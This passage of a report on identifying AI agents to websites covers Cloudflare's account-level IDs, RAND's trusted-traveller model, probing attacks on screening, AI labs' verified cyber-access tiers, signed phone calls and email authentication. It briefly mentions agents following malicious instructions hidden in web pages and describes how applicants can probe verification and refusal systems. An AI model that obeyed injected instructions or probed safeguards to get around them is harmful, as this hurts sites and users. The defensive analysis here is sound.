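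Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ban was a preliminary injunction, which applies only while a case continues, so overturning it didn't finally decide Amazon's claims. Amazon can still try to detect and block agents by technical means. But for now, the decision weakens the legal pressure on operators to identify their agents, because a company that expects to win in court has less reason to help a shop block its agent.

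The ruling also makes it less clear whom a site needs to identify. The court treats the user as the visitor, but a signature from Perplexity would identify only the company that runs the agent.

### One agent, many users

The same gap causes trouble whenever one user of a shared agent misbehaves. A hosted personal agent runs on its operator's servers, so requests for thousands of people can reach a site from the same network addresses, under the same name and signed with the same key. If one of those people tests stolen cards, the activity appears to come from the agent.

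Cloudflare says that when it detects an attack, the best response is often to block everything else from the same source. If the source is an agent platform, that also shuts out the honest users "who just want to order pizza". A signature makes the site more certain which platform the request came from, but the site still has to choose between tolerating the abuse and blocking everyone on the platform. The site could ask the platform's operator to find the abusive user in its account records, but the abuse could continue while the site waited.

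Cloudflare's remedy uses a different account, the one the user has with the site. Lee's *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* describes a Hashed User ID. When someone logs in, or an agent logs in for them, the request passes through Cloudflare on its way to the site. Cloudflare hashes the username entered, using a calculation that always turns the same text into the same string of characters and is designed to be impractical to reverse. The resulting ID stays the same each time someone or an agent logs in to that site with that username, whatever network address the request comes from.

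The IDs are calculated differently for each domain, so two shops can't use them to match their records on the same customer. Lee says that Cloudflare doesn't log or store the username itself. The site's owner can see which IDs are unusually active, notice that one has logged in from several countries in a day, and write a rule to block it.

A site can therefore act against one account that uses a shared agent without blocking the agent for everyone else. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), a summary of Cloudflare's November announcement, gives the example of an attacker using a personal agent on somebody else's account. Cloudflare also shows which recognised agents have acted for each account before, so a fraud analyst can see whether an agent is new to that user.

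The ID comes from the login details, so it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. An agent posing as a desktop browser still has to enter a username, and the site can block that account as easily as if the agent had signed its requests. Blocking abusive users this way doesn't require an agent identity scheme, although the site won't see which agent was involved if Cloudflare doesn't recognise it.

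The ID works only when the visitor logs in. Much of the reading and comparing in Cequence's sample probably needed no account, so the ID can't single out one abusive visitor there. It also identifies an account, not a person, so someone whose account is blocked can open another, though Cloudflare tries to flag sign-ups from throwaway email addresses. If a thief has taken over an honest customer's account, blocking the ID locks out the customer too. The ID would also have done little to help the marketplace, where the attackers were presumably trying a long list of other people's usernames. According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, the feature is in early access for large customers of its bot-management service, who have to switch it on.

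In a position paper of 5 November 2026, Cloudflare called for a more general approach, with open standards that would let an agent prove who runs it and whom it works for. It also announced a coalition to take the idea to standards bodies, but Rijo (2026) notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the coalition's members are unnamed. Cloudflare has separately proposed anonymous credentials, cryptographic tokens that let people prove something about themselves, such as that they are still within a usage limit, without revealing who they are. A site could use them to restrain one user of a shared agent without learning that person's name. Unlike the Hashed User ID, both ideas need the agent's operator to take part.

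## Lighter checks for identified agents and attackers who join

A site that recognises some agents can check them less and use the saved effort to check other visitors more. In the earlier example with a million visits, this was safe because no attacker had identified itself. If some attackers do, lighter checks make it easier for them to get through, and the site benefits only if it catches enough additional attackers among the other visitors to make up for this.

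The closest formal analysis of this trade-off is *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. It models an airport programme in which travellers who pass a background check get lighter screening. Staff spend the time they save on everyone else, so the total screening effort stays the same.

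### The break-even point

In the model, the probability of detecting an attacker is

P = 1 − e^(−r)

where r is the screening effort spent on each traveller. Detection rises quickly with the first bit of effort and then levels off as it approaches 100%. Jackson and colleagues took the curve from the mathematics of search, and experiments on how long people spend examining baggage X-rays have produced similar ones.

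Suppose screening catches 60% of attackers before the programme starts, which corresponds to an r of about 0.92. Half of travellers then gain trusted status, and staff halve the screening each of them gets and shift the saved effort to the other line. In the trusted line, r falls to 0.46 and detection falls to about 37%. In the other line, which has the same number of travellers, r rises to 1.37 and detection rises to about 75%.

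If every attacker stays in the ordinary line, the airport now catches 75% of them instead of 60%. If every attacker has gained trusted status, it catches 37%. In between, let x be the share of attackers in the trusted line. Overall detection is then

0.368x + 0.747(1 − x)

This equals 0.60 when x is (0.747 − 0.60) / (0.747 − 0.368), or about 0.39, so the programme improves security only if fewer than about 39% of attackers are in the trusted line. If staff cut trusted screening by three quarters instead of half, detection is about 20% in the trusted line and 80% in the other, and the limit falls to about 33%.

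The limit is below 50%, the share of honest travellers in the trusted line, because of diminishing returns. Moving the effort lowers detection by 23 percentage points in the trusted line and raises it by only 15 in the other. Smaller cuts bring the limit closer to 50% but never above it. At other levels of participation too, lighter checks on this curve can help only if the share of attackers who get them is smaller than the share of honest people who do. Under the same condition, identification raises the proportion of attackers in the unidentified pool.

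When participation is low, it therefore takes only a small share of attackers joining to lower overall detection. If 10% of travellers have trusted status and staff halve their screening, the limit is about 8% of attackers. At the 2.3% that Arkose found among legitimate agent sessions, the limit would be about 1.8%, and even if no attackers joined, detection among everyone else would rise only from 60% to 60.4%. A site that relaxed its checks on identified agents today would save too little effort to improve detection much among the rest.

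Good existing checks lower the limit too, because there is less to gain from improving them. If screening already catches 80% of attackers, half of travellers are trusted and staff halve the screening of those trusted travellers, the limit is about 31%.

### What happens when attackers apply

Jackson and colleagues then let attackers apply for trusted status. Four choices matter most in their analysis. The programme's designers choose how far to cut screening for trusted travellers and how thorough to make the background check, while attackers and members of the public choose whether to apply. A deeper cut in screening makes trusted status more attractive to both honest travellers and attackers. A stricter background check keeps more attackers out, but it may cost more and involve more personal questions, which puts honest travellers off.

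In one set of their cases, screening catches 80% of attackers before the programme starts. The background check rejects 70% of the attackers who apply and 20% of the honest applicants. The table gives four combinations, with the last column calculated from the detection curve.

| Public who apply | Attackers who apply | Best cut in trusted screening | Attackers who get through at the best cut | Attackers who get through at a three-quarters cut |
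|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 75% | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 25% | 25% | 56% | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| 50% | 100% | about 16% | 19.6 | 26 |
| 25% | 100% | none | 20 | 30 |

These combinations show the four types of outcome in the model. If many honest travellers apply and few attackers do, any cut in checks helps, and the deepest cut helps most. If a quarter of each group applies, any cut still helps, but the gain is small and a moderate cut is best. If all the attackers and half the public apply, a small cut improves security very slightly, but a deep one makes it worse than having no programme. If all the attackers apply but only a quarter of the public does, every cut makes security worse.

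An airport won't know how many attackers have applied, so it can't pick the best cut from a table. Jackson and colleagues advise aiming for conditions in which any cut would help. A better background check makes those conditions more common. With half the public and all the attackers applying, a check that rejected 90% of attackers and only 10% of honest applicants would lower the best result from 19.6 attackers getting through to 13.3.

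The model assumes that an attacker who fails the background check simply goes back to the ordinary line, which may overstate the risk from attackers who apply. A real terrorist who applied would risk arrest, and Jackson and colleagues think that publicising a few such arrests could deter others. The model also assumes that attackers keep coming to the checkpoint however good it gets. As they acknowledge, this makes its results too optimistic, because some attackers would choose another target.

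### Probing for the easy line

Attackers can also learn by trial and error which of their members get the lighter check. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) made this argument against CAPS, a computer system that US airports used to pick out suspicious passengers for a thorough search. A trusted-traveller programme picks out passengers rated as safe instead, but like CAPS, it gives some passengers less scrutiny than others.

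Their method relies on passengers knowing whether staff have searched them. A terrorist group sends a member on a flight with no weapon and no plan to do harm. If staff pull that person aside, the group tries someone else. Once a member has repeatedly gotten through without a thorough search, the group sends that member on the real attack.

Chakrabarti and Strauss compared CAPS with purely random searches. They assumed that an airport could search 8% of passengers thoroughly, that a thorough search would catch 75% of attackers, and that the ordinary check would catch 25%. If the airport chose all 8% at random, it would catch 29% of attackers. Under CAPS, it would choose 6% by their risk scores and 2% at random. An attacker who had passed enough trial flights would be searched thoroughly only if chosen at random, so the airport would catch 26% of such attackers.

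The loss is only three percentage points, and it depends on detection rates that Chakrabarti and Strauss admit they chose arbitrarily. But in their simulations, CAPS did worse than random searches once a group required only four trial flights without a thorough search before it attacked. Making the risk scores more accurate changed this very little.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that probing can also deter attackers. They imagined a lone terrorist whom the system has a 60% chance of selecting for a thorough search. The thorough search catches him 85% of the time, and the ordinary check 20% of the time. He attacks only if he has at least a 25% chance of success. If he attacks without probing, he succeeds 41% of the time. If he probes first, he gives up whenever staff search him thoroughly, which lowers his overall chance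 of success to 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%.

This result depends on the attacker having only one try. If a group could test two members, and the system rated each independently, the chance that at least one got the ordinary check would be 64%, and the group's chance of success would rise to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that real groups have an endless supply of members whom the authorities can't link to one another. Their reply is fair for terrorists but less reassuring for software.

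Both papers nevertheless favour better checks on everybody. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's example with random searches, increasing the share of attackers caught by the ordinary check from 25% to 40% raises overall detection from 29% to 42.8%. Martonosi and Barnett find that a small improvement in the check everyone goes through helps more than an equal improvement in picking out risky passengers, provided the thorough search improves by the same amount. For a website, this suggests strengthening protections that cover every visitor, such as limits on failed logins, before building a separate tier for identified agents.

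### A minimum check and random checks

The usual way to limit damage from attackers in the trusted line is to keep some checks on everyone in it. Jackson and colleagues never cut screening of trusted travellers by more than three quarters, because attackers might trick or coerce an honest traveller into carrying a weapon, and no background check on the traveller would reveal this. Similarly, an agent with an honest operator and a genuine signature could follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

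The minimum also affects what attackers try. Attackers who knew that nobody would screen them could bring larger weapons. The formula leaves this out, so it would still give a break-even limit of about 29% if half of travellers went through unscreened and baseline detection was 60%. Similarly, a site that stopped limiting what signed agents could spend would invite larger thefts.

How the site lightens its checks also matters. A blog post about the RAND model, *The efficacy of trusted traveler programs*, objects that real programmes usually drop a particular step, such as scanning shoes. An attacker in the trusted line then knows to put the weapon in a shoe. Lowering the rate of random thorough checks is safer, because the attacker can't tell which check is missing. A site could likewise run its full set of tests on a random sample of requests from identified agents, instead of switching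 off one test for all of them.

Airport security has moved partly in this direction with PreCheck, a US Transportation Security Administration programme that gives low-risk passengers faster screening. The Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening* (2014) lists unpredictability as a feature of a sound system, with some random assignment to different checks so that adversaries can't easily test the system.

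Random checks work best against an attacker who has to act many times. If a site fully examines 2% of an identified operator's requests, it has an 87% chance of examining at least one of 100 malicious requests, but only a 2% chance of examining an attack that takes a single request. The examination may miss the attack. If it finds the attack, a lasting identity lets the site end the operator's lighter checks everywhere, which it couldn't do to a returning visitor it didn't recognize. If many people share the agent, its honest users would lose the lighter checks too.

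### Why agents make this harder

Testing airport security takes a plane ticket and several hours, and it puts a person in front of security staff. An agent can test a site from another country in a fraction of a second and learn from the reply whether it got through. If the site blocks one identity, the attacker can try another. How many times the attacker can do this depends on the cost of each new domain or account and on whether the site can link them to the same person. Martonosi and Barnett's model of a lone terrorist with one try therefore fits poorly when an attacker has a hundred accounts.

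An identity is also much weaker evidence than a background check. The background check in RAND's intermediate case rejects 70% of attackers who apply. Web Bot Auth has no such filter, so attackers can get valid signatures for their agents, as illegal callers have done for their phone calls. If half of honest agents and half of malicious ones signed their requests, reducing checks on signed agents by any amount would not improve detection in RAND's model.

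A site should base lighter treatment on more than a valid signature. It could use the operator's record on that site, a contract that makes the operator pay for losses, or evidence that someone has examined the operator's business. A signature still helps because it lets the site link requests to the right record or contract.

Lighter checks may also save less for a website than for an airport. When airport staff spend less time on one passenger, they have more for the next. Much of a website's checking is automatic and takes little effort per visit, so skipping it for identified agents frees little for checking other visitors. The scarce resource is more often the time of the analysts who investigate alarms, or the patience of honest customers who have to solve puzzles.

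### Verified access to AI for cybersecurity work

AI companies already give lighter checks to people they have vetted for security work. A model that helps a company find weaknesses in its own software can also help a criminal find them first, so providers train models to refuse some requests and run filters that block others. As a result, defenders' requests have often been refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By June 2026, the leading laboratories were converging on selective access as the solution, which, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), gives AI companies a say in which defenders get the most advanced capabilities.

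OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking software patches. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which adds advanced security assessments and access to specialised models.

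An attacker who got into the Daybreak Red tier would gain far more than one who got into Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test on requests for advanced help, such as getting around a login or chaining several weaknesses into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

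OpenAI has kept that separation for its newest models. Under the terms in force in late November 2026, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Daybreak Red. Customers need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model. They may not resell access or share it with outsiders, and may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

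Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three tiers and requires more evidence for access to greater capability. An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and describe the work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access, for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test defences, is limited to 75 users. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent sample of its work or a client reference. Specialized Access, for tests on systems such as power grids, is limited to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

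RAND's model has a single trusted line, so one background check has to justify the same reduction in screening for everyone who passes. The companies use several tiers, so they can reserve the largest reduction for the applicants they know most about. The lowest tiers still rely heavily on proof of identity, which a criminal with a clean record and a plausible story could supply. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for certificates and past work, which is closer to a real background check, though an experienced tester can also turn to crime.

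The filters that block dangerous requests are automatic, so relaxing them for vetted customers doesn't free staff to watch everyone else, as lighter checks do in RAND's programme. It does let a provider keep strict safeguards for the general public without blocking legitimate defenders. Unlike trusted travellers, vetted customers can also directly improve security for people outside the programme by finding and fixing weaknesses. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in a widely used operating system kernel that could let an attacker gain extra privileges.

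Some controls become stricter for approved users. Anthropic requires them, except for some organisations, to let it retain their data so it can check for misuse. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login methods and will no longer allow long-lived access keys. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to use a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check connects a real person to the account, while the security key makes it harder for someone else to take over the account. The security key does not stop attackers who apply for trusted status themselves.

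Applicants can still probe the system, because they know whether the company has approved them and users can see whether the model refuses a request. OpenAI limits what applicants learn from a failed identity check by giving no details of the checks behind the result. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants apply again after seven days, which is fair to an honest applicant who forgot a document but also gives an attacker another try. Until then, unsuccessful applicants can keep using its generally available models, just as RAND's rejected attackers go back to the ordinary line.

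Neither company's terms include figures for how many attackers apply or how many the checks turn away, so outsiders can't calculate the break-even point. OpenAI has also found a technical error in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again, but it has not said whether any of those accounts belonged to attackers.

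## Signed phone calls and authenticated email as full-scale precedents

Verified-access programmes for AI are too new to show how attackers adapt to an identity scheme over several years. Phone calls and email offer a longer record. US phone companies have had to sign many of their calls since 2021, and mail systems have authenticated senders for about two decades. In both cases, many honest senders went unidentified for years, while some of the worst senders joined the schemes.

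### How a phone company signs a call

Caller ID is easy to fake, because someone who places calls over the internet can often choose which number the recipient sees. Scammers use this trick, known as spoofing, to pose as a bank or a neighbour. In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to make phone companies adopt a call-signing system called STIR/SHAKEN. The deadline was 30 June 2021, with extra time for small companies. But the system works only on networks that use internet protocol, and calls that cross older equipment lose their signatures, so only some calls arrive signed despite the mandate.

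The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the rules, describes how signing works. When a dentist's office phones a patient, the office's phone company creates a record containing the calling number and a grade, called an attestation, for how much the company knows about the caller. It signs the record with its private key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call, along with the address of the matching public key. Companies that relay the call pass the record on. The patient's phone company fetches the key, checks the signature, and can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

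There are three grades:

- A means that the company put the call onto the network, knows its customer, and has verified that the customer may use the number.
- B means that the company put the call onto the network and knows its customer, but has not verified the number.
- C means that the company can't vouch for the caller, often because the call came in from abroad.

Even an A attestation confirms only that the phone company knows the customer and that the customer may use the number, so a scammer who rents a number legitimately can qualify for one. The signature identifies the phone company, which then has to look up the caller, much as a signed web request identifies an agent's operator.

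To get permission to sign, a phone company needs a revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry company code, and an entry in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database describing how it keeps illegal calls off its network. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the system, counted more than 1,900 participating companies in 2025. Each pays a fee, which ranges from $450 to $97,500 for 2026. This is harder than buying a domain name and publishing a key, as Web Bot Auth requires. But according to the FCC, the process doesn't test whether the applicant is a legitimate business.

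### What an attestation reveals

The most regularly published figures come from TransNexus, which sells call-signing software and so benefits when more companies sign. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) draws on data from hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus products. Of the calls these companies received from other companies that month, 54.8% still had a signature on arrival. Robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls, and their share varied with the grade. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

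| Attestation | Share of calls received | Robocalls among these calls | Share of all graded robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 39% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 16% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 45% |

A C-level call was nearly five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level call, so the grades help identify robocalls, but they are a poor basis for blocking. About 92% of C-level calls were not robocalls, and some robocalls are legal, such as many appointment reminders. A phone company that trusted every A-level call would also let through about two fifths of the graded robocalls.

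These figures don't show whether unsigned calls are more likely than signed ones to be robocalls. If the 3.2% rate for "all calls" includes unsigned calls, then about 3.5% of the calls without a reported grade were robocalls, slightly below the B-level rate. But the 3.2% comes from a chart of signed robocalls, and the three graded rates average 2.9% when weighted by volume, which is close enough to suggest that "all calls" may mean signed calls only. The calls without a reported grade also include some signed calls, since 54.8% of calls were signed but the grades cover only 47.5%.

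TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) reports separately on the ten companies with the highest robocall rates among the calls they signed. These companies gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed, down from 89.4% a year earlier. Among all calls with a reported grade, the share with an A was also 71%.

The signer's name is therefore more useful than the grade. Each signature identifies the company that issued it, so the receiving company can learn from experience how reliable each signer's A grades are. TransNexus recommends tracking signers' reputations in this way. A website could do the same with the operators of signed agents.

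### Why almost half of calls arrive unsigned

The 54.8% in August was the highest share TransNexus had seen. According to figures the company gave the FCC, the signed share had fallen from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, even though more companies were signing. It had recovered to 44.5% by the following February. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) attributes the missing signatures to calls that cross older equipment along the way, so a company can sign every call it sends and still have many of them arrive unsigned.

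Calls between large carriers are much more likely to be signed than calls between smaller ones. TNS (2026), which sells call-analysis services to carriers, found that 85% of traffic between seven of the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of traffic between smaller carriers. Smaller carriers have been slower to replace their old networks, partly because of the cost. The large carriers had already reached 85% in 2023 (TNS, 2024), so they don't seem to have improved since.

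Coverage is also low where abuse is concentrated. According to TNS (2026), 85% of the top carriers' mobile and landline calls are signed, but only 35% of their internet-based calls are. For smaller carriers, the shares are 21% and 13%. The FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), a report to Congress, finds that a disproportionate number of unlawful calls come from internet-based phone companies. A scheme can thus identify most ordinary traffic but much less of the harmful traffic.

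An unsigned call may come from a scammer or from a farmer whose rural carrier has an old exchange, and the recipient's phone company can't tell which from the missing signature. Some signatures are probably removed deliberately. Trade associations, including one that represents debt collectors, told the FCC that scammers route calls through older connections to strip the signatures. That method would work, although debt collectors have an interest in blaming somebody else because they make many automated calls and want carriers to stop blocking those calls.

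### What the FCC thinks has failed

The FCC's May 2026 proposal is mostly about dishonest or careless companies inside the system. Its best-known example is Lingo Telecom, which gave an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls. The calls used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to urge people not to vote in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. Lingo had relied on its customer's own claim to be entitled to use the numbers. In another example, the American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B.

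Phone companies earn money from the calls they carry, which is part of the problem. ZipDX, a conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls in its analysis. If that is right, other companies could easily identify the main culprits, but they would lose revenue by refusing their traffic.

The body that grants companies permission to sign calls has rarely withdrawn it for improper signing. In 2025 it revoked the permission of 99 companies that hadn't paid their fees and 99 that hadn't supplied revenue data, and later reinstated 60 of them. Only seven lost permission because the FCC had deleted their database entries. According to the FCC, the body has never permanently expelled a company on its own initiative except for unpaid fees or missing data. The body replies that it pursued some complaints about improper attestations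 and the companies corrected the problem.

The FCC would make every phone company investigate the companies it takes calls from. Those companies would have to provide details of their owners, copies of identity documents and a real business address, and disclose any recent regulatory trouble. STI-GA would have to make similar checks before allowing a company to sign calls. To give a call an A rating, a company would generally need to have assigned the number itself or to see a certificate from the company that did.

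The proposal would also require companies to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over internet protocol, except emergency and other public-safety calls. Calls from older networks would be exempt, as would calls that gateway companies receive from abroad. The FCC considers the remaining unsigned calls "presumptively unlawful" because every company that could send one must already sign. Meunier and Major, by contrast, hold that a missing web signature is no evidence about the sender. The two views can both be right, because a missing signature is suspicious only where honest senders are required to sign and able to do so.

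The FCC also asks whether a blocking rule would lead dishonest companies to connect only through older equipment, where the rule wouldn't apply. It therefore also proposes to ban companies from deliberately choosing an older route when a modern one is available, though it would have to show intent.

### A database that can shut companies out

The FCC can already cut a company off without relying on signatures. Phone companies may accept calls directly only from companies listed in its Robocall Mitigation Database, which has more than 11,000 entries. Bercu (2025), who runs the Industry Traceback Group, which tracks suspicious calls to their source, told Congress that the power to cut companies off gives the system "real teeth". In September 2026 the FCC (2026) removed 14 companies and gave all others two days to start blocking their calls.

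Companies that have been shut out can try to return under another name. The FCC's further proposal of July 2026, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database*, includes measures to keep removed companies from re-entering. This may be difficult because starting an internet phone company takes little more than rented servers and a virtual office. In 2024 the traceback group came across 714 phone companies while tracing suspicious calls, 275 of them for the first time. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that the group found an average of at least 30 new ones a month the following year, and that some database entries used the stolen identities of real companies.

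### Fewer complaints about spoofing

If signing works, complaints about faked numbers should fall more than complaints about other unwanted calls. The FCC's figures through 2024 fit this fairly well.

| Year | Faked caller ID | Robocalls and junk faxes | Calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 38,657 | 92,043 |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 46,189 | 97,677 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 39,436 | 70,753 |
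| 2023 | 31,594 | 31,042 | 57,917 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 33,137 | 73,028 |

Complaints about faked caller ID fell by 49% from 2021, the year of the main signing deadline, to 2024. The other two categories of complaint fell by 28% and 25%. Complaints about faked caller ID kept falling in 2024, when the others rose. This is the best sign in the public data that call signing has reduced the abuse it was designed to prevent.

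The evidence is still weak. People may have stopped bothering to complain, and one complaint can count in several columns. The FCC and phone companies also introduced other measures in those years, including more blocking, that could have reduced spoofing even without signatures.

The number of robocalls has changed less. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received 44.5 billion robocalls in the first ten months of 2025, almost 2% more than in the same months of 2024. But October's total of just under 3.8 billion was nearly 24% lower than a year earlier, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025). These counts don't separate scams from lawful robocalls, so they can't show whether harm fell.

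### Faster tracing

A call may pass through several companies, each of which knows only which company handed it the call. Investigators used to need a separate subpoena for each company. Now the traceback group starts with the recipient's phone company and asks each company in turn where the call came from. Since January 2024, companies have had to answer within 24 hours.

A signature can shorten a traceback by naming the company where the call started. In 2025, that company had signed the call in 65% of tracebacks. STI-GA says signatures make tracing faster, which is probably true, but nobody seems to have measured the time saved. The FCC credits the response deadline and its investigators' growing skill for much of the improvement.

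That 65% also bears on the claim that bad actors opt out. Tracebacks cover only a selected sample of suspicious calls, but in most of them the originating company took part in the scheme. Callers didn't have to avoid signatures, because they could find a company that was willing to sign for them or didn't look closely. About 75 tracebacks also led to spoofed numbers that had wrongly been given an A, and in some cases the company named in the signature had never handled the call.

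Tracing a call to its source helps only if someone then acts against the caller. In 2024 the originating company warned or cut off the caller in 69% of completed tracebacks, down from 84% the year before. Fines have been less dependable. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the man behind the fake Biden calls, $6 million, but in 2024 the government collected no penalties under the law against illegal robocalls and spoofing.

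### From spoofed calls to SIM cards and texts

Scammers have changed their methods as spoofing has become harder. The *Illegal Robocalls Issue Brief* (2025) from USTelecom, the trade association behind the traceback group, reports that criminals who once used foreign internet phone companies now run SIM boxes inside the United States. A SIM box places calls through many mobile SIM cards, so each call looks as if it comes from an ordinary subscriber. Because the mobile carrier assigned the number itself, it may correctly give the call an A-level attestation. USTelecom also says that criminals have shifted from calling people indiscriminately to targeting particular victims.

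TNS estimates that more than 15% of calls tagged as spam were linked to SIM farms, which are collections of these boxes. Tracebacks also suggest a shift to domestic sources, since about half ended at a foreign source in 2020 but fewer than 10% did in 2025. Some of this shift may not be real, because the figures rely on phone companies' own statements about where they are based, and the FCC suspects that some foreign companies have set up token US operations.

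Having to buy SIM cards and SIM boxes hurts scammers who rely on mass calling, since spoofing a number costs them almost nothing. But a criminal who makes fewer, better-targeted calls can still take a lot of money from each victim.

The evidence that scammers moved to text messages is less clear. STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover texts, so they are an obvious alternative. Fraud reports to the Federal Trade Commission show $470 million in losses in 2024 to scams that began with a text, more than five times the 2020 figure. But reported losses to scams that began with a phone call also rose over those years, to more than $900 million. If scammers had mainly swapped calls for texts, losses from calls should have fallen. Many scammers seem to use both. According to TNS, criminals took advantage of a ransomware attack on Kettering Health, a hospital group, by sending its patients a coordinated mix of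 robocalls and texts to get their card details.

Complaints about spoofing could therefore halve while total phone fraud grew. Fraud might have grown even faster without signatures, but these figures are not enough to show that.

### What email authentication proves

Email resembles Web Bot Auth more closely than phone calls do, because the identity is a domain name that anyone can buy. Email authentication combines three standards. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the recipient's mail provider checks against a key published by the signing domain. With DMARC, the provider checks that a domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line. The owner of the "From" domain can ask providers to reject messages that fail this check or send them to the spam folder.

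If a message from a bank's domain passes all three authentication checks, the recipient can be fairly confident that the bank's systems sent it. But a criminal who registers a domain with a similar name can publish the same records and pass the same checks. Authentication prevents the criminal from using the bank's exact domain, provided the bank has asked mail providers to reject messages that fail.

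Spammers adopted email authentication early. In 2004, when SPF was still new, the email-security company MX Logic examined more than 400,000 spam messages and found that 16% came from domains with SPF records. A mail provider that treated an SPF pass as evidence that the sender was trustworthy would have helped spammers. Providers came to use authentication to attach a history of complaints to a domain without worrying that somebody else had forged the messages, much as TransNexus recommends using call signatures.

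For years providers kept accepting mail that lacked these protections, because so many honest organisations hadn't set them up. Google and Yahoo tightened their rules together in February 2024. Anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users had to adopt all three standards, make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing mail, and keep the share of messages reported as spam below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for large senders to its consumer mail service in 2025, and Google began rejecting more non-compliant mail that November.

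Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion messages, in 2024. This shows that a few large recipients can change senders' behaviour quickly once they are willing to refuse mail. It doesn't show how much spam or fraud disappeared, because the count would fall whether a newsletter published its authentication records, a spammer gave up, or a spammer published records and kept sending spam.

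The limit on spam reports may do more to reduce harm, because it applies to senders who authenticate correctly and then send spam. Google could enforce it only because authentication shows which domain is responsible. A spammer can still abandon a domain and buy another, but starting again takes time because mail filters tend to be stricter with new domains that suddenly send a lot of mail.

### What is different for AI agents

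When a phone company signs a customer's call, it also grades how well it knows that customer. A Web Bot Auth signature identifies the agent's operator but contains no grade for the person using the agent. Operators could add one, for example to distinguish users who have proved their identity from those who have only given an email address, which would help a site decide how far to trust a purchase. But operators earn money from their users, as phone companies do from callers, so they would have a similar reason to grade generously. Experience with signed calls suggests that outsiders would need to check these grades, and that operators would need to face a real risk of losing permission to issue them.

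Liability is also weaker under Web Bot Auth. A phone company that signs carelessly risks a fine or removal from a database that every other US phone company has to respect. A large email sender that breaks the rules may lose access to most of its readers. Web Bot Auth has no regulator and no list of approved operators, so each site has to decide what to do about a bad one. A company such as Cloudflare could block an operator across many sites, but that would be a commercial decision about its customers' traffic, made without a regulator's legal duties.

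A signature on an agent's web request is much more likely to reach its recipient than a signature on a phone call, because web requests don't cross old telephone exchanges. If an agent's request arrives unsigned, it will usually be because its operator didn't sign it.

Refusing unsigned traffic is the hardest part for websites to copy. The FCC can propose blocking unsigned calls because the law already requires phone companies to sign them. Gmail can refuse unauthenticated bulk mail because hardly any private person sends 5,000 messages a day. A website can't refuse all unsigned visitors to its ordinary pages, because most of them are people who have no signature. It could require signatures from any visitor that makes thousands of requests an hour, but an attacker could then spread the requests over many addresses, as scammers spread their calls over many SIM cards.

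## Which attackers an identity requirement prices out

Spreading an attack over many identities makes sense only while each identity earns more than it costs. Abuse pays as long as

v × n > c

where v is what the attacker makes per action after other expenses, n is the number of actions an identity can perform before somebody shuts it down, and c is the cost of the identity.

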